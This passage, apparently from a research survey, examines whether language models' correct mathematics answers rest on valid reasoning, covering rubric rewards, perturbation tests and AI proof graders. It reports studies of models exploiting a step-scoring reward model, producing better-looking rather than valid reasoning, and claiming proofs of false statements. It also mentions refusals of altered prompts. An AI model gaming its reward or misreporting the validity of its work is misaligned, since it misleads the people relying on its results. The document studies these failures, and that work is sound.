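Even if outcome rewards improve reasoning compared with no training, a different reward might improve it more. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking rubric for each training problem. The rubrics accept any valid method but have requirements such as checking conditions and linking each step to the next. They trained a small model to mark solutions against the rubrics and used its marks as the reward, replacing the outcome reward of 1 or 0.

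On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the share that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from about 8 problems to about 19. The share with at least one right answer, sound or not, rose from about 58% to 84%. On about a fifth of the problems, the model still found the right answer only by unsound reasoning.

Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the model's longer solutions. These counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they cover only faults the rubrics could detect.

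The change looks smaller in the human labels. Annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) after outcome training and 153 of 457 (33%) after rubric training. The rubric-trained model gave more correct answers with sound reasoning, but about as many with unsound reasoning as the outcome-trained model.

The human labels don't suggest that Gemini, which also judged which solutions were sound, favoured the model trained on its own rubrics. It wrongly flagged about 16% of sound solutions from the outcome-trained model and 17% from the rubric-trained one. Mang and colleagues say that it made very few such errors, but it flagged 93 of 555 sound solutions. It also flagged 97% of the unsound ones, so the figures for sound solving are more likely to be too low than too high.

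A more serious doubt is whether the rubrics caused the improvement. They came from a much stronger model and may have passed on some of its knowledge of how to solve the problems. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the obvious control, having Gemini score solutions without rubrics, would have cost too much.

### Combining process and outcome rewards

A rubric is one kind of process reward, which scores the working. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off. An outcome reward is cheap but doesn't show which step went wrong, while a process reward gives more detailed feedback but is harder to obtain and easier to exploit if badly designed. The simplest compromise is a weighted average. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) defines one as

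R = λ × (share of steps that are correct) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0),

with λ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The choice matters. Compare a derivation that has nine correct steps out of ten but ends in a slip with a shortcut that has three correct steps out of five and the right answer. At λ = 0.5, the derivation earns 0.45 and the shortcut 0.80. At λ = 0.9, they earn 0.81 and 0.64.

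Ye and colleagues warn that such blends can be unstable. The step-scoring model was trained on older solutions, but the main model's writing changes during training, so the scorer increasingly has to judge solutions unlike those it was trained on. The main model can then learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Ye and colleagues therefore use the step scores only to choose which solutions to train on, discarding right answers with poorly rated working and keeping a balance of right and wrong answers.

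In their test, discarding the worst-rated half of the right answers removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning. That is modestly better than discarding half at random, which would have removed about 50%. Flawed solutions would make up about 18% of the remaining right answers, down from about 26% before the discard.

Another approach is to rank the right answers to each problem by the quality of their reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tried this on problems that combine text and images. Outcome training increased the number of right answers, but not the number that were also supported by their reasoning. With ranking, 54.7% of answers were both right and supported by their reasoning, compared with 47.4% after outcome training.

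A process reward can also improve how the reasoning looks and little else. In *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework* (2026), the reward included a measure of how fully the model set out its reasoning. That measure rose from 50.68% to 72.20%, while the share of correct answers fell from 56.62% to 55.94%. The paper suggests that the model's attempts at a problem often all had the same answer, so only the other parts of the reward could distinguish them. It also notes that the measure doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid. *SARL* (2026) gave equal weight to correct answers and to the structure of the reasoning, and found that accuracy differed only slightly from using either reward alone.

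Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, aimed to reward reasoning that the model uses. They trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem. To measure how much it relied on its written reasoning, they cut the text short at various points and checked whether the model still favoured the same answer. Outcome training raised accuracy, but reliance on the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the trained model's reasoning was both little used and hard to follow, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

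Adding a reward for reliance, or for reasoning from which a second model could work out the answer, improved both qualities without reducing accuracy. But neither reward requires the reasoning to be valid. A model that miscounts the steps in a process, relies on that count and reaches the right answer by coincidence could score well on both.

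## Do repeated runs and altered problems expose a guess?

An auditor who doubts a model's answer can run the same problem again or change the problem. These checks are practical versions of the philosophers' conditions, global safety and sensitivity. Global safety concerns errors that the same method could easily have made, and new runs or new numbers reveal some of those errors. An auditor can roughly test sensitivity by altering the problem so that the old answer is wrong or no answer exists.

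How much a test reveals depends on what the auditor changes. In the moving-point problem, the model undid six stages when it should have undone six sets of three stages. A model that always makes this mistake still gets the right answer, so repeating the problem won't expose it. Moving the end point won't either, because the mistake still gives the right answer wherever the point is.

Changing the number of runs is more useful, because the faulty method works only when that number is a multiple of three. With four runs the method fails, but the correct answer is still (−7, −1), so a model that had memorised the answer would pass. Five runs is the best choice because the correct answer is then (7, 3), while the faulty method gives (−7, 1) and a model recalling the memorised answer would give (−7, −1).

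### Running the problem again

Answers to hard problems often vary from run to run. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians and had three models attempt each question 20 times.

| Model | Correct runs, out of 2,000 | Questions solved at least once | Correct runs per solved question, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
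| GPT-5.5 | 1,043 | 75 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 406 | 40 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 294 | 44 | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved more questions than Gemini but was much less consistent. It solved 19 of its 44 questions in at most three of the 20 runs.

A low success rate like this doesn't prove that the model was guessing. A model may be able to produce a sound derivation but find it only occasionally, and that kind of luck is harmless. When newer models attempted the same questions once each in September 2026, all of them failed on the same four. Weaker models had already solved two of those four in May, when they had 20 attempts.

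People also use repeated runs to get better answers. One method, best-of-N, has a scoring model pick the best of N solutions. Another takes a vote among the N final answers, sometimes weighted by the scores. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether such methods also remove right answers with bad reasoning. They used Llama and Qwen models on competition problems, and human annotators checked the selected solutions.

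More samples generally raised both the score based on final answers and the score that also required sound reasoning, but a gap remained between them at every sample size. The gap was widest for pass@N, which needs only one right answer in N attempts. Pass@N was far ahead of best-of-N when judged by final answers, but it lost much of that lead once the annotators removed the unsound solutions. Wang and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length, so their results don't show how large the gap is for current models.

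Voting works when errors are scattered. If Mathema ran his random calculator many times, its wrong answers would be spread over many numbers, and no single one would be likely to win. Sam's calculator calls every number prime, so its votes would be unanimous even for numbers that aren't prime. Voting also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. Suppose that of 100 runs, 25 derive the right answer, 20 reach it by a shortcut, and 55 give various wrong answers. The right answer wins with 45 votes, but a solution picked at random from those 45 has a 44% chance of being a shortcut.

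### Changing the numbers

In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) generated variants automatically. They had GPT-4o write a short program to solve each problem and kept the programs that reproduced the reference answer. GPT-4o then proposed new numbers, and the programs calculated the new answers. This gave variants of 1,121 grade-school word problems and 268 harder competition problems.

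GPT-4o answered 93.7% of the original word problems correctly but only 75.7% of the variants. It solved all five variants of only 58.8% of the word problems it had first answered correctly. For the competition problems, that share was 34.3%. Taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the share in seven of eight comparisons across four models.

Yu and colleagues read these shares as the proportion of problems that a model truly understands, which is too harsh. Experts who checked 100 problems from each set for them found errors in 8 of the word problems and 17 of the competition problems, often because a quantity that should be positive had become negative. Even a model with a sound method will get five variants in a row right only 77% of the time if it slips on one in 20. If the faulty word problems also count against it, its score falls to about 71%. That accounts for more than half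 of the shortfall from 100% to 58.8%.

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard version of each of 279 competition problems, changing as little of the text as they could. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one. Neither version keeps the original answer, so a memorised answer always fails.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
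|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The best models' scores barely fell on the simple versions, so those models had not merely memorised the answers. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, probably had memorised some of them. Its score on problems from the public training set fell from 32.3% to 7.3% when the problems were changed, while its score on problems from the test set rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%.

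The hard versions are more difficult to interpret. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. This is true for 20 of the 720 ways to choose three presenters in order, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 further trials it was right half the time, and about a third of its mistakes were of this kind.

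A problem that needs a new method is usually harder, so a model can fail it without having relied on memory. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by each of two models and estimated that carrying over an old assumption or technique caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. These estimates are rough, but under either one, most failures on the hard versions had some other cause.

By 2026, changes in wording caused the best models little trouble. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Jeffrey, 2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of AIME problems. Most frontier models still performed well, while open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude was the exception among the frontier models because it refused many of the altered prompts, which is not evidence that it had guessed the answers to the originals.

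Altering a single problem can still make strong models less accurate on it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict, from a model's internal signals, whether it will still solve a problem it got right once that problem is altered. Rephrasing one olympiad problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these cases to show that their alterations can mislead models, so the cases don't indicate how often this happens.

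### What three variants can show

A simple calculation shows how far a pass should reassure an auditor. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 30% of a model's correct answers come from shortcuts and the rest from sound methods, and that a sound method solves each variant 95% of the time. Let s be the chance that a shortcut solves a variant. If success on one variant is independent of success on the others, given the method, then the chance that an answer which passes three variants came from a shortcut is

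0.3s³ / (0.3s³ + 0.7 × 0.95³).

If s is 40%, this is 0.019/0.619, or about 3%. If s is 90%, it is 0.219/0.819, or about 27%, only slightly below the 30% the auditor started with. Even ten variants would then reduce it only to 20%. A variant is therefore useful to the extent that it defeats the likely shortcuts, and an auditor who can't identify those shortcuts can't estimate s well.

The independence assumption is often false. Suppose shortcuts succeed on 40% of variants on average because 40% of them always work and the rest never do. After three passes, the chance that the model used a shortcut is then 17% instead of 3%, and more variants of the same kind cannot expose the remaining shortcuts. Results clustered strongly on the word problems in *ReasonAgain*, where GPT-4o solved 79.5% of the variants of problems it had first got right. If its failures had been spread at random, it would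 have solved all five variants for about 32% of those problems, but it did so for 58.8%.

Under the same assumptions, a failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sound method fails at least one of three variants about 14% of the time. Sound methods account for 26% of the answers that fail a variant if s is 40%, but 55% if s is 90%. In the second case, most of the answers the auditor rejects came from sound methods.

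### Making the old answer wrong

The closest workable form of a sensitivity test is a problem with no valid answer. *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (Rahman, Ye and colleagues, 2024) begins with a girl who receives 3 cookies, eats 5, and is then given 3 more. Many models calculated 3 − 5 + 3 and answered that she had one left. For a larger test, GPT-4 turned valid competition problems into unsolvable ones, and human annotators confirmed 363 of them.

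Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of ten models, noticed the flaw in 33.3% of these problems without a warning and in 95.9% with a correct hint about the flaw. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems whose flaw GPT-4 had missed on its first attempt, so the flaws are unusually well hidden and the 33.3% may be low. The 95.9% may be too high, since a model that called every problem flawed would score 100%.

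Valid problems are therefore a necessary control. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one valid problem and one made physically impossible by a changed value or assumption. Without a warning, three recent models failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In a later test of four models from one company, the instructions offered "flawed" as a possible verdict and asked for an explanation of the defect. Three of the four models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones. The models may therefore have rejected more impossible problems partly because they had become more willing to reject any problem.

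Flaws in research-level mathematics are harder to detect. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 99 questions that mathematicians had submitted for a benchmark and reviewers had rejected as contradictory, incomplete or ambiguous. A model had to diagnose the flaw to get credit. The open model GLM-5 had the highest average, 49.5%. GPT-5 averaged 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%.

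Newer models do better on a related test by Dekoninck and colleagues, which asks them to prove false statements. Since August 2026, each statement has been a conjecture or prediction that a recent paper refuted. Any claimed proof of a false statement must be wrong, so proofs are easy to grade. A response gets three points for identifying the statement as false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, one for silently changing it, and none for claiming to have proved it. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%.

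GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to the August edition and never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and admitted in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. The October scores vary widely, and they don't follow the models' ability to find right answers to research questions:

| Model | Right final answers, October 2026 | Score on false statements, October 2026 |
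|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon finds more right answers than Claude Opus 5.5 but scores about half as high on false statements. Its score of 39.8% is possible only if at least 40% of its responses received one point or none. Gemini's proofs therefore call for much more caution than the first column suggests.

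Adding a contradiction to a problem is a less direct test. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), an entry to the contest that Štefánik and colleagues organised, used competition problems with an added premise that contradicts the others. One small model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, didn't flag the contradiction in any of 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them, so it clearly hadn't checked whether the premises were consistent.

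A model can miss a contradiction in a problem and still reason validly from the premises it uses. Suppose a problem states that x + 3 = 5 and asks for x, and an auditor adds the premise that x is odd. A model that answers 2 has ignored the new premise, but 2 still follows from the equation. The test detects the failure to check the question.

### Answers that are hard to guess

Problem writers can make guessing unlikely to succeed, instead of testing for guesses afterwards. The Leipzig contributors had to write questions with a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer", such as a polynomial or a formula. Under the guidelines, someone who made several guesses without working out any details should have no realistic chance of being right. Stump and colleagues report that this was sometimes hard, because several questions turned out to have only a few possible answers.

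The number of possible answers matters most when a model gets many attempts. Someone picking at random from four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. With the AIME's 1,000 possible answers, the chance is 2%. But real guesses aren't random, as Mang and colleagues found when they asked a small model for answers with no working. A wide range of permitted answers therefore protects against guessing only if many of them are plausible.

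Some answer formats also make it easier for a faulty derivation to produce the expected answer. Contests often ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator so that the answer is a whole number. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, a wrong probability earned full marks because its numerator and denominator had the correct sum. Asking for the fraction itself would have exposed the error, and an auditor can make that change to an existing problem without altering the mathematics.

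Question writers can also guard against informed guesses. For their earlier sets of research questions, Dekoninck and colleagues had a model read each source paper and discarded questions whose answers it could reasonably infer from earlier work. Their current procedure also checks whether a question gives away its own answer. By August 2026, 25 of the 57 questions in their monthly set came from papers that had settled an open problem, so nobody had published those answers before. These measures remove some of the easiest ways to get a right answer without a valid argument, but they don't show that a right answer has a valid argument behind it.

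### Where these tests stop working

Many important results have no obvious variants. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is one particular map, and changing one of its coefficients would usually stop it from being a counterexample. A reader can check that map directly, without variants. A long proof of a single theorem is harder to check. An auditor could drop an assumption that the theorem needs and see whether the model still offers a proof. That would show whether the model tends to claim too much, but not whether the original proof has a gap.

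Failing a variant doesn't show that the original reasoning was unsound. One model that Ren and colleagues audited proved its answer by searching for six consecutive primes with a given product. With a much larger product, the same search would take too long and the model would fail the variant, but its original answer would still be proved. Huang and colleagues made some of their hard variants by choosing numbers too large for a search.

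A model can also fail because the test limits how much text it can produce. When Ishraq and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B the contradictory problems, in 79% of attempts it reached the limit of 16,000 tokens (units of text) before giving a verdict. The contest organisers allow up to 100,000 tokens.

The contest's labels suggest that the results of such tests may depend more on the problem than on the model's reasoning. A right answer counts as "spurious" if any type of alteration lowers the model's accuracy on the problem by at least 25 percentage points, and as "robust" if none lowers it by more than 10. In all 20 cases where two of four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels were the same. Ishraq and colleagues matched 28 of 34 labels by estimating how long a model would need to reason about each problem and calling the quicker ones robust. They chose that rule after looking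 at the same labels, and on an easier set of problems the relationship was reversed. Still, four models are unlikely to have reasoned soundly on exactly the same problems, so a "spurious" label is weak evidence that any particular solution was a guess.

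## How well can people and models grade a written proof?

When a result has no useful variants, the only way to check the argument for it is to read it. Mathematicians grade proofs this way, and language models now do the same at much lower cost. The grader judges whether the written argument is valid, rather than just checking the final answer. Good models grade most proofs sensibly. But models also pass some proofs that experts reject and reject some that experts pass, especially when the models have no correct solution to compare with.

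### Marks and first errors

Contest graders usually work from a marking scheme, which divides a proof into parts and assigns points to each, often totaling 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes the marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. In the problem, P(x) is a polynomial of degree n that has no repeated roots and isn't zero at x = 0. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial a_k x^k + … + a_1 x + a_0 that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Contestants must prove that P has a non-real root.

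The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. The marks are as follows:

- 1 point for showing that it is enough to consider n = k + 1.
- 2 points for finding two divisors with a zero in the same place. Leaving out one root at a time gives n divisors, each with a zero coefficient. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, so the zeros have only n − 2 places to go.
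- 2 points for deducing that the polynomial without either of those two roots has two zero coefficients in a row.
- 2 points for proving that no such polynomial can have only distinct real roots.

A solution that stops after the second part gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed argument for the last part gets at most 5. Testing particular polynomials earns nothing. A score of 5 therefore reflects good progress, but the theorem remains unproved because the contradiction depends on the last part. A reader who only wants to know whether the proof works can accept a 7, or a 6 if the missing step is easy to supply.

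A grader can also look for the first step in a proof that doesn't follow. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found this too crude for model-written proofs, because the first error is often trivial and a worse one comes later. They asked experts to separate recoverable errors, which a small correction would fix, from fatal ones, which break the whole argument.

One of their examples is a model's proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The model shows that any shortest curve must have constant curvature, and so be a circle, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. A wrong sign in step 5 can be fixed, but the error in step 9 is fatal because the model never proves that a shortest curve exists. The same kind of argument would show that 1 is the largest whole number, since every whole number above 1 has a larger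 square and so can't be the largest. The conclusion about circles is true, so the model reached a lucky correct answer through an invalid proof.

### People, step scorers and whole-proof readers

Researchers usually measure automatic graders against human experts, who don't always agree with each other. Five people with experience of high-level contests scored the solutions that Ma and colleagues collected. When two or more scored the same solution, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. For research mathematics, the best graders may be the people who know the question best. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that in First Proof, a set of research questions, the mathematicians who wrote the questions also graded the answers.

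A step-by-step scoring model labels each step of a proof as correct or incorrect. To train one, researchers need many labelled steps, which are expensive to get from people. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, got them from Lean instead:

1. A Claude model wrote each proof in ordinary language and paired every step with a line of Lean code, without seeing whether Lean accepted it.
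2. Lean checked the code in order. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failed step and all later ones as incorrect.
3. A second model tried to remove the cases where only the code was at fault.

This produced 10,634 proofs. After training on them, a small Qwen model labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2%. The dataset's labels are imperfect. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps labelled as faulty, taken from the two most common types of mathematical error, and judged 26 of them sound.

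Most automatic graders are general language models that read the whole proof at once. Some are given only the problem and the proof, while others are also given a reference solution, a marking scheme or both.

### ProofBench

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench to find out how much this extra material helps. It has 435 solutions by three models to 145 problems from six major contests. Experts scored each solution from 0 to 7. The table shows how many points each grader's scores differed from the experts' on average.

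| What the grader saw | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.11 | 2.84 |
| Also a reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| Also a marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Also both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.34 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped every model much more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 scored the weakest proofs, those that deserved 0 to 2 points, about 1.7 points too high on average.

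The best automatic grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and takes the median of five separate scores. Its average error was 0.926 points, and it came within one point of the experts on 77.7% of solutions. These results are less impressive because many of the solutions were very poor. Ma and colleagues report in their conference slides that the median expert score was 1, so a grader that gave every solution 1 point would have been within one point at least half the time. When o3 saw only the problem and the proof, it came within one point on 49.5% of solutions.

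ProofGrader also used the same marking schemes as the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its scores agreed less well with the experts'. Some of the original agreement must therefore have come from the shared schemes, an advantage a grader won't have with a new theorem.

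Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which the grader's scores had often been far from the experts'. The grader gave too many points to solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced techniques, even when their central claims were false. It sometimes treated a fatal error as a small gap in the explanation. When its scores were too low, it had often penalized an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof or deducted points twice for one flaw.

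In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They inserted errors with known point deductions into correct solutions to six olympiad problems. They measured agreement between graders on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and larger disagreements count more. Two experts scored 0.76 against each other. No model reached 0.70 against the experts, even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best model scored 0.53 without them. The test had only 48 solutions, so small differences between models mean little, but the drop without reference material agrees with ProofBench's results.

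A good reference solution can make up for a weaker grader. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap open models with a reference solution agreed with pass/fail grades about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a tenth of the cost or less. Nobody has a reference solution for a theorem that was unproved until the model's attempt, so graders are weakest on new results, where people need them most.

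### Flawed proofs that pass

At university level, even good model graders pass many proofs that experts fail. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 problems. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows minor gaps in the explanation.

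The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable of the seven models, passed 74.1%, including 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. These figures imply that about one in six of the proofs it passed were flawed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

A grader can have about the right pass rate and still grade badly. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall rate.

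Several models graded especially generously in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. In complex analysis, some graded more harshly than the experts because they penalized proofs for missing routine steps that specialists leave out. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

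### What an F1 of 65.1 means

AdvancedMathBench tests graders on 888 model-written proofs that experts checked from beginning to end. The best grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 on a measure that Kong and colleagues call Balanced F1.

Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of two percentages, precision and recall. If a grader is looking for flawed proofs, precision is the share of the proofs it flags that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed proofs that it flags. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. Balanced F1 uses the same formula, but a is the grader's score on sound proofs and b is its score on flawed ones. A grader that passes everything has a = 100 and b = 0, so its Balanced F1 is 0, although it would be right half the time if half the proofs were sound.

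DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 78.1 on sound proofs and 55.8 on flawed ones, for an overall score of 65.1. The score on flawed proofs depends on the model's reasons for rejecting them as well as its verdicts. A rejection earned full credit if the model found the errors that the experts had found, three-quarters if it found the main error, and half if its reasons were poor. The table shows both the verdicts alone and this stricter score.

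| Grader | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

A grader can also be right by luck. Some of the rejections in the third column were correct but based on the wrong errors.

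GPT-5.5 passed 112 flawed proofs. About two-thirds had errors in the reasoning, such as an unsupported leap, a circular argument or a false claim, and most of the rest were incomplete or badly put together. It also rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about omissions that mathematicians normally allow, equivalent ways of stating something, or harmless notation.

Two features of the test make graders look worse than they would on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues kept only proofs that another model had judged inconsistently over repeated attempts, so the easy cases are missing. They also count a proof as correct only if the experts found no error of any kind, so a grader that passes a proof with one harmless sign error is marked wrong.

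One way to catch more flawed proofs is to have a model read each proof several times and reject it if any reading finds an error. Kong and colleagues trained their own grader and had it read each proof eight times. On 94 test proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of sound proofs it passed fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. Under a majority vote, a flawed proof would pass if only one reading found the error.

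Another remedy is to make the grading model spell out every step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested this on 21 research-level proofs. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 flawed ones. The two it missed made false mathematics look rigorous in areas where the model's knowledge was weak. When the model had to expand each step and justify every outside result, it caught all 10 but failed to accept 3 of the 11 valid proofs. In one of these, it did not accept that a certain group was linear, which specialists in the field take for granted. The sample is too small to give reliable rates.

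### The newest graders

Newer models are better at grading olympiad proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four of them on two sets of human-graded proofs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Grader | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
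| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 |

These scores aren't comparable with those on AdvancedMathBench, which uses harder mathematics, a different formula and proofs chosen to be hard to judge. On the 200 proofs that Lean labelled, the same four models labelled every step correctly only 71.7% to 80.3% of the time. All four mislabelled the same 26 proofs, perhaps because they share weaknesses or because some of Lean's labels are wrong.

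Graders have little trouble with familiar mathematics. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an experiment in which models proved all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and an AI judge classified the proofs. Two experts reviewed some of the judge's classifications and corrected only a few. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made no errors. But these theorems are more than two thousand years old, and every model was trained on many proofs of them.

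### Models that grade their own work

The easiest grader to use is often the model that wrote the proof. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied self-grading in 37 open models on nine kinds of task. If a model keeps trying a problem until a grader accepts its answer, the gain from grading is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

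For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of its right answers. If the grader also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points.

Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from grading their own answers, somewhat more from a grader in the same family, and most from one in a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One reason self-grading helped least may be that many newer models already check their work as they go, so another check by the same model adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

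A program could check the answers to the tasks, and the models were small by current standards. A grader that accepted a lucky answer counted as correct, so the study can't show how well models detect bad reasoning in their own work.

The evidence on whether models favour their own written proofs is mixed. On ProofBench, Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average but o3's about right, while o3 scored its own slightly too low. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for proofs from the grader's own model family after adjusting for proof quality and each grader's general strictness. The main danger may therefore be errors that the writer and grader share, more than favouritism. A model that accepts a false lemma when writing a proof is likely to accept it again when grading the proof.

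In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. New instances of the same models accepted 84% of these solutions, including all 17 from GPT-6 Astra Pro, the strongest model. The 84% measures agreement between instances of the same models, and Jenne and colleagues say that real verification would need experts.

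### Errors in human papers

AI graders have had some clear successes with proofs by people. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, where GPT-5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem described certain functions incorrectly, a problem his co-author had noticed a few months earlier. That theorem still seems to hold, but in some of the other papers the AI found counterexamples to published theorems.

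All five of the AI's reports were correct, which suggests high precision, but the sample is small. If only 55% of such reports were right, all five would still be right about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez points out that nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, so the experiment gives no estimate of recall.

A model's report of an error is more useful than a passing grade because it is easier to check. If the report explains why a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can confirm this in a few minutes without trusting the model. Checking a passing grade means reading the whole proof.

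AI can also read much faster than people, which can help them find possible errors in a very long proof within a day. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. In it, Masullo claimed to prove a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Another expert had been reading the draft for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. In the note as Torres quotes it, Vakil doesn't say how serious the problems were or whether an expert had confirmed them.

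### Writing for the grader

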